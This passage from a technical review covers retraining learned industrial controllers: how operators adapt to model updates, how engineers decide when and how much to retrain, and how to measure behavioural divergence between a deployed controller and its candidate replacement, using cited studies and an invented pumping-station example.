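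| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new classifier ranked cases better than its predecessor, but misclassified at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had classified correctly. The new logistic regression classifier for deaths in hospital misclassified 60% of such cases.

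Given the compatibility score of 0.40 in that last result, the new classifier can be right in at most $0.4a + (1 - a)$ of cases, where $a$ is the share the old one got right. This is less than $a$ whenever $a$ is above 0.625. So if the old classifier labelled more than about 63% of patients correctly, the new one labelled fewer correctly, even though it ranked them better. This is possible because the ROC area does not depend on the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive". A shift in the cut-off could account for many of the new errors.

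The old classifiers were also weak, since they were trained on only 200 examples, and some of their correct answers were probably luck that no better model would repeat. A plant controller that already works well has fewer lucky answers for its replacement to lose. Still, the results show that more data alone doesn't make an update compatible, which is why Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the training objective. A later section covers this method.

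### Whether people notice

Marvin's players lost 16 cents whenever they accepted a new error, so they soon had reason to suspect a change. Without such immediate feedback, people can be bad at telling whether a system has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people recruited online to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the program randomly picked either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model without showing which.

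The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches per search, while the newer one returned 20 and ranked the correct matches much higher. After each search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. The screen showed them the number of results and the waiting time for both searches. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 judgements, about the rate expected from guessing.

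Mohanty and colleagues report that participants recognized a change 57% of the time but recognized that the model had stayed the same only 38% of the time. Participants therefore said the model had changed in 62% of cases when it had not, slightly more often than when it had. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people are better at spotting changes, but these figures suggest that participants favoured "changed" whether or not the model had changed. The photo was usually different each time, and different photos produce different numbers of matches, so participants could easily mistake a change of photo for a change of model, or the reverse.

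The newer model still affected what people did. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results, and the odds that they would declare two photos a match were 46% higher. They also rated it as more accurate, at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the older model. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour. An update can apparently change how people work without their knowing it happened.

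This update did not make participants worse at the task. They found 62.6% of the true matches in the results with the newer model and 56.1% with the older one, and about 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. The improvement was small given how much better the newer model was, but this does not contradict the box-sorting result, because with only eight searches and a random model each time, nobody had built up habits that an update could disrupt.

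Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of the website Civil War Photo Sleuth for two weeks. The users knew there was a new model and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody had told them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. One user thought the old model was slower, although retrieval times were identical. Others disagreed about which model handled facial features better, and one suspected that the new model could read writing on the photos. People who know only that something has changed may come up with their own explanations of how it changed.

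### When only the reasons change

An update can also change a system's explanations without changing its recommendations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied this case on its own. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. An AI gave its prediction and highlighted the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. In the next 15, everyone got the same predictions for the same cases, but the groups differed in how often the highlighted features matched those the old model would have highlighted: always, about half the time or almost never.

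Changing the explanations did not reliably alter how often people's final answer agreed with the AI's, either in the mushroom experiment (361 valid participants) or in the two loan experiments (394 and 412). People's feelings about the AI did change, but only in the loan task, where they had opinions of their own. When the explanations moved from features people thought irrelevant, such as the applicant's home state, to sensible ones such as income, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations in the group with the largest change. It fell by 0.39 when the explanations moved the other way.

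Wang and Yin may be too confident in arguing that, because they made the changes unusually obvious, subtler ones in practice are even less likely to affect how often people follow the AI. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so those who read the new explanations could not find out that the explanations mattered. After the first half, only 98 of the 361 participants judging mushrooms could correctly answer all three questions about the old model's patterns. Most of the others had no accurate expectation that the update could violate.

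Among the participants who did understand the old model, those who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate, although it was right in 12 of the 15 cases in every group. Wang and Yin suggest this is because people are used to new versions of products being better. An operator who shares this assumption might see an odd move by a new controller and assume there is a good reason for it that he can't see.

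### Drivers and software updates

Drivers who supervise assistance software resemble plant operators more closely than people who judge one recommendation at a time do. The car steers and brakes continuously, and the driver steps in when something looks wrong. Manufacturers also change the software remotely, sometimes overnight. Most of the evidence on these drivers comes from interviews and questionnaires, which show how drivers experience an update but not how much it affects their driving.

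In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires constant supervision, describes trying each new release on the same stretches of road. If it does something really bad on a stretch several times, he stops using it there until the next release. Other users said they would stop using a bad release altogether. One used the software less between updates because it would only do the same things again.

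*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 users of the same software between March and July 2024. It counts adjusting to updates as part of the work of supervising the car, along with monitoring it and taking over. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because later interviewees would have been driving with newer software. Most of the 17 used the system for at least 90% of their driving, and many learned about it from YouTube, so they are probably more interested in updates than the average driver.

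Kim's (2024) dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, measured drivers' understanding of driver-assistance systems more directly. Drivers tended to understand a new system better when it shared features with their previous one, and to have difficulty with features that worked differently, as one would expect if people carry old expectations over to a new version. Drivers who had tried a new system that controls the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident, while those who had tried a new collision-warning system were more confident but did not understand it better. Collision warnings are rare, and a short drive without one teaches the driver little about when they occur.

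Longer experience leaves a similar gap in users' understanding. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers read about the limitations of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, in the manual and then used it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth, but limitations they never met on the road dropped out of their mental models. In the AAA Foundation's *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models*, new owners who had used the same kind of system for six months understood it better than drivers with minimal training, but less well than thoroughly trained drivers.

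Neither of these studies changed the system partway through. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (October 2026) proposes long-term trials that would. They would test whether drivers recognize the system's new limits and keep records that link any decline in drivers' readiness to a particular software version.

### From advice to plant control

None of these studies used plant operators. Bainbridge's steelworks experiment did, but her subjects ran the process by hand. Applying the findings to a control room therefore takes judgement, and some fit better than others.

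Outdated expectations should also harm performance in a plant. The harm occurs when past experience leads people to check some situations less closely than others and an update moves errors into those situations. Both conditions hold in a plant. Trained operators may be more careful than crowd workers playing for cents, but care does not help much if it is directed at the wrong situations. An operator who watches the controller closely during storms, because the old version performed poorly in them, is no better prepared for a new version that performs poorly on quiet nights.

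The size of the effect will not carry over to a plant. Marvin's players had to decide about every object, whereas a plant controller acts unless somebody stops it, so an operator who notices nothing has in effect accepted the action. The game also offered a perfect alternative, "compute", but taking over a plant by hand is often worse than leaving a good controller alone, particularly for an operator who has had little practice. Needless takeovers after an update could therefore do real damage, whereas a needless "compute" lost the player only 4 cents. However, plants have alarms and interlocks that catch some of the failures operators miss, and the game had no such safeguards.

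Relearning is harder when errors take time to show. A player found out at once that a label was wrong. At the pumping station, suppose a new controller leaves the tank too low at 11 p.m. and the town runs short of water at 7 a.m. By then a different shift may be on duty, and the morning's heavy demand looks like the cause. The Tesla driver took the car back to the same stretch of road, but an operator who suspects the controller can recreate an earlier day's demand only on a simulator.

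Plant operators may also miss some changes in a controller's behaviour. They spend months with one controller, while participants in the photo study had a few minutes with each model, so operators should detect changes better than chance. But plant conditions vary, as the photos did, so if a pump starts an hour early, the operator can blame the weather, a leak or a faulty level sensor before suspecting the software. The study's participants at least knew that the model might change, because the researchers kept asking them about it. The results for explanations are less relevant, because many plant controllers don't explain their actions.

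How quickly operators recover will depend on what has changed. Marvin's players had 75 objects, with about 11 errors among them, to learn the new boundary. If a plant controller needed a takeover once a month, its operators would wait 11 months to see as many errors. Liveline's figures would allow a new version as often as every five weeks. At that rate, operators would see roughly one failure per version and could never finish learning where any version goes wrong.

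But operators do not need an error to learn the controller's ordinary responses, because they see them many times a day. Within a week or two, the operators at the invented station would probably be used to pump B starting first, though they might not find out how the new controller handles a burst main until a main bursts.

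## Deciding whether to retrain and how much to change

Operators have to relearn some of a controller's behaviour whenever a company replaces it, so engineers should first check that the controller is the problem. Its performance score can also fall because a sensor has drifted, a pump has worn or the weather has made the plant harder to control. Even when the controller is out of date, a smaller change than full retraining may be enough.

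### Noticing a decline

In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings*, Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) suggest retraining a heating and cooling controller for university buildings when its average reward over short intervals keeps falling. However, the reward can also fall because conditions have become harder. At the invented pumping station, it would fall week after week as summer demand grew, even if no policy could do better.

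Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, allow for this by monitoring demand alongside performance. They simulate a district heating network, where an MPC controller decides how hot the water should be when it leaves the heating station. For each 12-hour window they calculate eight features, the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. They then measure how far the window lies from normal operation:

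$$T^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $z$ holds the eight features, $\mu$ holds their averages over 35 days of acceptable operation, and $\Sigma$ describes how they varied together in that period. If cost and demand rose together in that period, a high cost adds little to $T^2$ when demand is also high.

The threshold for $T^2$ is 15.51. If the features followed a normal distribution, which they do only roughly, about 5% of acceptable windows would exceed it. To avoid reacting to these windows, the researchers let the controller adapt only after $T^2$ had stayed above the threshold for three days. Because $T^2$ measures distance in any direction, unusually good performance can also raise it.

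Adding up small deviations may make a slow decline easier to catch. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, simulated a plant that separates methane from carbon dioxide using a solid that adsorbs carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. A neural network predicted the plant's performance, and an optimizer used the predictions to choose operating points. The researchers added up the deviations in methane purity since the last optimization and retrained the network when the total grew too large. As the adsorbent lost capacity, this triggered retraining before the plant broke any limits.

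There is no standard threshold for deciding when to retrain. *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (Alastanos, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya, 2022) describes tests of several thresholds for when a learned controller should resume learning as a simulated reactor slowly changes, but its summary gives no figures.

### Finding the cause

A trigger shows that something has changed but not what. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues) lists deteriorating instruments, along with changes in the plant and its feed, among the reasons that MPC performance declines. Only some of these causes call for a new controller.

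Retraining can make a sensor fault worse. Suppose the level sensor at the pumping station reads five percentage points low, so the pump that should start at 40% full starts at a true level of 45%. A controller retrained to correct this would learn to start the pump at a reading of 35%. When a technician later recalibrates the sensor, the pump would start at a true 35%, which is too late. Operators would have seen the starting level change twice, when recalibration alone would have fixed the fault.

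Mallick and colleagues simulated a case that raises the same problem. The water left the heating station one degree cooler than the controller had requested, and their program adjusted the controller to compensate. That is sensible if the cause is unavoidable heat loss. If the cause is a badly calibrated instrument, repairing it would be better, but $T^2$ could be the same in both cases.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing the plant with a model. Chemical Processing's *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control* describes a European project, Autoprofit, that uses a small automated experiment to build a model of the current plant. Its software runs this model with the original controller, in parallel with the plant, to find out whether the disturbances or the plant itself has changed. Engineers retune the controller if the disturbances have changed and rebuild its model if the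 plant has. For paper machines, *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes* shows how to tell a changed process from changed noise using only routine operating data.

When a learned controller's score falls at the plant, engineers can run the controller in its original simulator on recent records of demand and prices. If the simulated score falls as much as the real one, conditions have become harder. If it stays steady, the plant or its instruments have probably changed.

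A better policy may not exist in either case. A few trial training runs in an updated simulator can show how much performance a new policy might recover. For example, a worn pump uses more electricity under any policy, so if the best trial candidate saves only 0.2%, repairing the pump makes more sense.

### Choosing the smallest change that works

If the policy is at fault, engineers can work down the following list and stop at the first change that restores acceptable performance.

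| Change | What operators can still rely on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the policy alone | Everything they know about the controller | Conditions go beyond those it can handle |
| Adjust limits or targets | Its usual responses away from the limits | Good operation needs different responses inside the limits |
| Retune a few parameters | Often the general pattern, though timing and size may change | The controller's model or structure is wrong |
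| Add a bounded correction | Every action, to within the bound | The plant needs a larger correction, or the actions are on/off |
| Continue training from the current weights | Often much of its behaviour, but with no guarantee | Training changes responses that were still good |
| Train afresh | The limits and the overall aim | Chance picks a different policy that scores as well |

An adjusted limit is easy to explain to operators. If the station's engineers raise the minimum tank level from 30% to 35%, the controller behaves as before until the tank gets near 35%. But a policy trained without that limit does not plan for it, so the tank might drop to 35% every night.

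Retuning can preserve the response operators see when the plant changes. In *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), a learning program adjusted only the gains of a PID controller, which set how strongly it reacts to errors. As the simulated plant gradually became 30% more sensitive to the controller's actions, the program changed the gains to keep the original response. However, changing only a few parameters can still change behaviour a lot. Forbes and colleagues show an MPC controller whose response to a new setpoint ranges from aggressive to sluggish depending on a single weight.

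Mallick and colleagues first tried retuning, which restored acceptable performance after the one-degree offset and after a moderate change in heat demand. It failed after a larger change in demand, so they rebuilt the controller's neural-network model of the plant and reset the tuning adjustments to zero. Where retuning worked, the controller became more cautious and held temperatures steadier. Operators could have noticed this difference even though $T^2$ had returned to its acceptable range.

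A bounded correction keeps the old policy running and adds a limited adjustment. One way to do this is to take a weighted average of the old and new controllers' actions:

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{old}} + w\,u_{\text{new}}$$

Alastanos and colleagues use such an average to phase in a learned controller, increasing $w$ as its expected return improves. If engineers instead cap $w$ at 0.1, a valve that opens from 0 to 100% can never be more than 10 percentage points from where the old controller would have put it. Averaging doesn't work for pumps that are either on or off. It can also fail with valves, since the average of two good actions may be a bad one.

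Retraining a network from its current weights can be quick. When the carbon dioxide in the feed of the simulated gas plant rose from 40% to 50%, methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. Rebello and colleagues retrained the network this way on only 43 new samples, and the optimizer then found an operating point with 90.3% purity that met all the limits.

A network trained only on recent data can lose what it learned about older conditions, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Naug and colleagues recommend mixing old and recent data to prevent this. But when the adsorbent in the gas plant was gradually losing capacity, training on samples from a range of capacities led to operation outside the limits. Training on samples taken at the final capacity kept purity above 92.4% once the plant had settled. The network had no input for the adsorbent's capacity, so it could not match samples to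 the current condition. Mixing old and new data is safer when the controller can observe what has changed. Engineers would need a simulator to produce samples from a condition the real plant hasn't reached yet.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) proposes that a controller trained in simulation keep learning on the real plant, so operators would never have a fixed version to get used to. Naug and colleagues instead retrain offline, so engineers can check each new policy before releasing it.

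Sometimes the controller has to be trained from scratch, for instance when the station gets a third pump and the old network has no action for it. In other cases, training from scratch exposes operators to the run-to-run variation described earlier. A later section covers ways to train a replacement that stays close to the deployed controller.

### How engineers maintain model predictive control

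Companies have maintained MPC for decades, usually with an engineer involved. Forbes and colleagues (2015) report that Saudi Aramco had more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities. Front-line engineers checked daily or weekly whether operators were using the controllers and whether the underlying PID loops worked properly. Specialists typically reviewed model quality monthly or quarterly.

To rebuild a model, engineers make small changes to the plant's inputs and record the effects. At one Aramco refinery, software moved seven inputs at once for about four days. The software could also estimate the new models, but engineers still compared them with the old ones. Forbes and colleagues argue that engineers should understand what changed in the process before they install a new model, because otherwise they can't support it properly. They also see less need for fast automatic adaptation in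 the chemical industry, since most of its processes change slowly or rarely.

MPC has an advantage here because engineers can often correct part of its model. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data* (Kano, Shigi and colleagues) presents a method for finding the individual sub-models, each linking one input to one output, that no longer match the plant. In a test on a simulated distillation column, two of the six sub-models had large errors, and the method identified both from routine data. Engineers could then rebuild those two and keep the other four.

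In a neural-network policy, the same weights affect many responses, so engineers usually can't replace one part in this way. Even in MPC, correcting one sub-model can change the controller's other moves, because it calculates all its moves together.

Maintenance is still difficult. Kano and colleagues cite a Japanese survey of 305 MPC applications in which 44% of respondents named passing on engineering know-how as a maintenance problem and 33% named responding to declining performance.

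### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

Yokogawa's learned controller at ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. For six months they reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. According to ENEOS, the technology has been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

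According to Yokogawa, the policy changed at least once in four years of operation. After the trial, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and in April 2022 "a new version of the AI control model" took over. Yokogawa had modified the model for greater stability, using ENEOS's data and information on how the controller had behaved.

However, a joint announcement by ENEOS and Yokogawa (2023) says that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), whose authors work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, says that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining. These statements are compatible with the April update if the plant changes did not require a new model and Yokogawa improved the existing one anyway. They could also refer to a later shutdown.

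Yokogawa therefore changed the model at least once, probably by retraining it, since it trains these models on a simulator. The company does not describe the change in enough detail to confirm this. Plant staff later said they were building another model, to hold the liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and would go back to the current one if the new one didn't work. It is unclear from these accounts whether the new model entered service.

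ENEOS and Yokogawa report that their learned controller maintained stable control through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. This suggests that a learned controller can cope with considerable change without frequent retraining. However, both companies have an interest in the technology, and they have not published a comparison with a regularly retrained controller.

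Operators found the controller's behaviour strange at first. Although they had reviewed its recommendations for six months, some phoned a member of the plant's staff during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. In April, the plant and the controller changed during the same shutdown, so an operator who noticed something odd would have had trouble telling which change was responsible.

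### Frequent small updates or rare large ones

A company that updates rarely leaves the plant running longer on an outdated policy, while one that updates often makes its operators relearn more often. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the plant drifts steadily, so that $t$ weeks after an update the old policy loses $dt$ pounds a week. Each update costs $R$ pounds in training, mistakes and needless takeovers. With an update every $T$ weeks, the average weekly cost is

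$$C(T) = \frac{dT}{2} + \frac{R}{T}$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2R/d}$. If $d$ is £20 and $R$ is £1,000, the best interval is 10 weeks.

Part of $R$ probably grows with the amount of drift since the last update. If that part is proportional to $T$, it adds the same amount to the weekly cost whatever the interval, so only the fixed part affects the best choice. Training afresh makes the fixed part large because runs vary. If a gentler method cut the fixed part to £40, the best interval would drop to two weeks. Frequent updates make sense only if each one changes the controller's behaviour very little.

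However, operators are less likely to notice small changes. In the earlier example, the candidate starts the first pump an hour sooner than the deployed controller. If engineers spread that change over four updates, the pump starts only 15 minutes earlier each time. Operators might adjust without realizing it, or they might still expect the pump to start at 40%. The box-sorting and mushroom experiments do not show which would happen, because each had only one update.

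Mallick and colleagues warn that updating a controller continuously can cause forgetting and unnecessary changes, so they adapt theirs only when $T^2$ stays high. But Naug and colleagues found that a building controller they never updated performed significantly worse over time, while the one they retrained kept up with changing conditions. *Improving the Performance of Robust Control through Event-Triggered Learning* (2022) similarly argues that when a plant changes slowly or rarely, a regularly retuned controller will outperform a more robust one that is left unchanged.

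The same paper proposes using a statistical test to switch between a cautious fixed controller and faster ones learned from new data. In a plant, the cautious controller could take over after a sudden change, giving engineers time to find the cause and prepare an update while operators work with behaviour they already know. When the drift is slow and no limit is at risk, engineers can wait until enough changes have built up to justify a single, clearly announced update.

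## Measuring how far a retrained controller differs from the one it replaces

Engineers can compare a retrained controller with the deployed one by giving both the same recorded plant conditions and checking how their actions differ. They can also run each controller through the same disturbances in a simulator and compare how the plant responds. Each test can miss differences that the other finds.

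The *behavioural divergence* between two policies is a measure of how differently they act in the same state, averaged over a stated set of states. Several such measures exist, and the suitable one depends on the equipment and on whether the controller acts partly at random.

### Replaying logged states

A replay starts from the plant's log, which must contain everything the controller received at each step. Engineers feed the logged inputs from each step to both controllers and store the two actions without sending either to the plant. They should first check that the deployed controller reproduces the actions in the log. If it doesn't, the log may lack an input, or operators may have been running the plant by hand.

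Let $a_i$ be the deployed controller's action in logged state $i$, $a'_i$ the candidate's, and $N$ the number of states. For pumps that are on or off, the simplest measure is *action agreement*, the share of states in which both controllers choose the same action. Two valve positions almost never match exactly, so for valves the engineers count positions within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as the same:

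$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|a_i - a'_i| \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

*Mean action distance* shows how far apart the actions are:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |a_i - a'_i|$$

If a controller adjusts several outputs, the engineers should divide the difference in each output by its working range. Otherwise, differences in a flow measured in litres per hour would outweigh differences in a valve position measured in per cent.

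Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested similar measures on neural networks that steered a simulated car. They compared each network's steering angle with that of an automated expert in the same recorded scenes. One measure sorted the angles into left, straight and right and counted mismatches. A plant engineer could likewise sort valve moves into opening, holding and closing. Another measure added up the differences over a stretch of time before dropping the sign. Without their weighting for the car's speed, it is

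$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|\,\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(a_{i+t}-a'_{i+t}\right)\right|$$

Suppose that over eight steps the candidate's valve position alternates between 2 percentage points above the deployed controller's and 2 below. The mean distance is 2 points, but the differences add up to zero. If the candidate's valve is always 2 points higher, the mean distance is still 2 points, but the differences add up to 16. The constant offset is more likely to move the plant into a new operating state, while the effects of the alternating one mostly cancel out, though it wears the valve.

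### Running both controllers through the same disturbances

In a replay, the candidate's actions have no effect, because the next logged state is always the one that followed the deployed controller's action. This can hide a difference that operators would see every day. At the invented pumping station, the state includes which pumps are running. Suppose the deployed controller starts pump A first and the candidate starts pump B first, but the candidate was also trained with a penalty for needless switching. Whenever A is running in the log, the candidate keeps it on, so the controllers agree. They disagree only at the few steps where no pump is running and one has to start. In the plant, the candidate would start B and keep it on, so B would run on every ordinary day.

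For a disturbance test, the engineers start both controllers from the same simulated state, apply the same disturbance and let each run until the plant settles. Any random variation, such as noise in demand, should be identical in the two runs. It also helps to run each controller once without the disturbance, so that the engineers can tell the response from what the controller would have done anyway. These are invented results for a morning when demand rises by half for three hours:

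| Measure | How to read it | Deployed | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether pumping rises or falls first | Rises | Rises |
| Delay | Time until the action departs from the undisturbed run | 45 min | 15 min |
| Size | Largest drop in tank level below the undisturbed run | 12 points | 7 points |
| Settling time | Time until the level stays within 2 points of the undisturbed run | 5 h | 3.5 h |
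| Equipment starts | Pump starts in the 24 hours | 3 | 6 |

The candidate holds the level better, but it starts pumps twice as often. The station's reward has no penalty for starts, so the return would not reflect the extra ones. Operators would hear them, and the maintenance crew would eventually have more worn motors to deal with.

Engineers without a detailed simulator of their own plant can practise on public ones. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated reactors, extraction columns and crystallizers, and tools for generating disturbances. It was designed for comparing learned controllers with nonlinear MPC, but engineers could equally use it to compare two versions of a learned controller.

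### Small differences that grow and large ones that cancel

A small difference in a replay can become a large one in operation. Suppose that a reactor's temperature deviation $x$ grows by 10% at every step if the controller does nothing:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

The deployed controller applies $u = -0.3x$, so the deviation $x$ shrinks to 80% of its size at each step. The candidate applies $u = -0.05x$, so the deviation grows by 5% per step. The log comes from a well-controlled plant in which $x$ never exceeds 0.1 K, so the two actions never differ by more than 0.025 K and agree in every logged state under a tolerance of 0.05 K. But under the candidate, a deviation of 0.1 K would grow to about 10.8 K after 96 steps.

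*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a general version of this for controllers that learn by copying an expert. In some seemingly harmless settings, the performance loss from running even the best possible copy can exceed its action error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst case, and a retrained controller is not trained to copy. But the same risk applies to any comparison that uses only the old controller's states.

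The problem also occurred in Codevilla's experiments, where two networks with the same average steering error could drive very differently, and a network with a very low error could drive terribly. The researchers suggest that errors in random directions make the car weave slightly around the right course, whereas a steady error in one direction eventually causes a crash. Their best measures had a correlation with driving quality more than 60% higher than that of the usual squared error.

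If a full simulator is unavailable or slow, a simple model can partly replace it. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) fed recorded sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands into a basic model of a car's motion. Differences between the resulting paths tracked driving success better than differences between individual commands. A waterworks could similarly use inflow and outflow to calculate the tank levels that each controller's actions imply, then compare those levels.

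Large differences can also cancel, as they do when two controllers start identical pumps in a different order. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example from a control-software project, shows both effects in three simple mathematical models of plants:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

Here $s$ is the variable that engineers use to write a system's response over time as a fraction. Without feedback, $P_1$ and $P_2$ respond almost identically to a sudden change of input, while the response of $P_3$ grows without limit. With simple feedback, $P_1$ becomes $100/(s+101)$ and $P_3$ becomes $100/(s+99)$, which are nearly the same, but $P_2$ becomes unstable. The ν-gap, a measure from 0 to 1 that takes feedback into account, is 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_3$ and 0.89 between $P_1$ and $P_2$. Frank (2018), in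 *Control Theory Tutorial*, traces these examples to a textbook by Åström and Murray and likewise concludes that engineers need a measure of how a change affects the whole feedback loop. The examples vary the plant rather than the controller, and the ν-gap applies to linear systems, so the measure is of limited direct use for a neural-network policy.

An engineer who finds a disagreement in a replay may want to know whether it matters. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a way to find out using a simulator:

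1. Let one policy run the simulation and ask the other at each step what it would do.
2. When they disagree, save the state and let the second policy take over for a fixed number of steps.
3. Record where it ends up, restore the saved state and let the first policy carry on.
4. Repeat the whole process with the roles swapped, because each policy visits states that the other does not.

They point out that two driving policies may overtake a car on different sides and then end up in the same place. To find disagreements with lasting effects, they compare the last states on the two branches, using both policies' estimates of how valuable each state is.

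A plant engineer would need to adapt the length of the branches and the ranking. Amitai and Amir let the second policy run for 5 steps in one game and 10 in a driving simulation. At the pumping station, 10 steps cover only two and a half hours. If a mistake at 11 p.m. leaves the town short of water at 7 a.m., the branch has to last at least 32 steps. Their ranking also scores the switch from A to B as zero, since the two branches end in equally valuable states. Engineers therefore need a separate ranking for changes that operators can see or hear. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same branching procedure to infer two policies' preferences, which could help explain a disagreement that engineers have already found.

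### Comparing probabilities

For controllers that act partly at random, researchers often compare the probabilities of the actions. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities that two policies give to action $a$ in some state, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities match and large when $q$ gives little probability to actions that $p$ often takes. Suppose one pump is enough, and the deployed controller chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23 with the deployed controller as $p$ and 0.31 with the candidate as $p$. The *symmetric* form averages the two directions, which gives 0.27 here, so it doesn't depend on which controller comes first.

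KL divergence fails for *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If the deployed controller always starts A and the candidate always starts B, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The same happens if one controller sets a valve to 40.0% and the other to 40.1%. A single disagreement in a thousand states makes the average infinite, so the measure can't distinguish a trivial change from a complete one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that some of the reassuring results on how errors grow when a policy copies an expert assume that the copy is close to the expert in measures of this kind, which is not feasible for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

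The problem does not go away when a policy has only a little randomness. Many learned controllers draw a valve position from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For two such curves with the same $\sigma$, in either direction,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the means are 2 percentage points apart, the KL divergence is 2 when $\sigma$ is 1 point and 200 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, though the plant would respond almost identically in the two cases. KL divergence can also be positive when the actions are identical. As Bloor and colleagues note in describing PC-Gym, engineers may make a stochastic policy deterministic by always using its mean. Two policies with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2 points have a symmetric KL divergence of 0.56, but they would then put the valve in the same position.

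Hussing and colleagues used symmetric KL for the comparisons between training runs described earlier. To avoid numerical problems, they computed it on the policies' raw outputs, before the function that squeezes them into the allowed range. This can exaggerate differences near the ends of the range. For a valve that can move from 0 to 100%, raw outputs of 3 and 5 would become openings of about 99.8% and 100%. Hussing and colleagues also ran the policies for 100 steps and added up the distances between their actions, to check that a lower divergence meant closer actions and not just more random ones.

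In their tasks, a divergence of about 1 was an important threshold for staying similar over many steps. With equal standard deviations and a single action, this corresponds to means about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The threshold isn't useful for a plant controller that always uses the mean. For that controller, the engineers should use action agreement and mean distance.

### Two compatibility scores for control

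The compatibility score from the box-sorting research counts answers that stay correct. A controller has no single correct answer, so engineers have to decide what counts as success in each test. They could use two definitions. In disturbance test $x$, let $A_{\text{old}}(x)$ be 1 if the deployed controller's response is acceptable, for example because it keeps the tank within its limits, and 0 otherwise. $A_{\text{new}}(x)$ is the same for the candidate. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the two responses match within stated tolerances for direction, delay, size, settling time and equipment starts, including which pump starts. Then

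$$C_{\text{acceptable}} = \frac{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)\,A_{\text{new}}(x)}{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad C_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)\,A_{\text{new}}(x)\,S(x)}{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose the engineers run 200 tests with these results:

| | Candidate acceptable | Candidate not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployed acceptable** | 186, of which 130 the same | 4 |
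| **Deployed not acceptable** | 6 | 4 |

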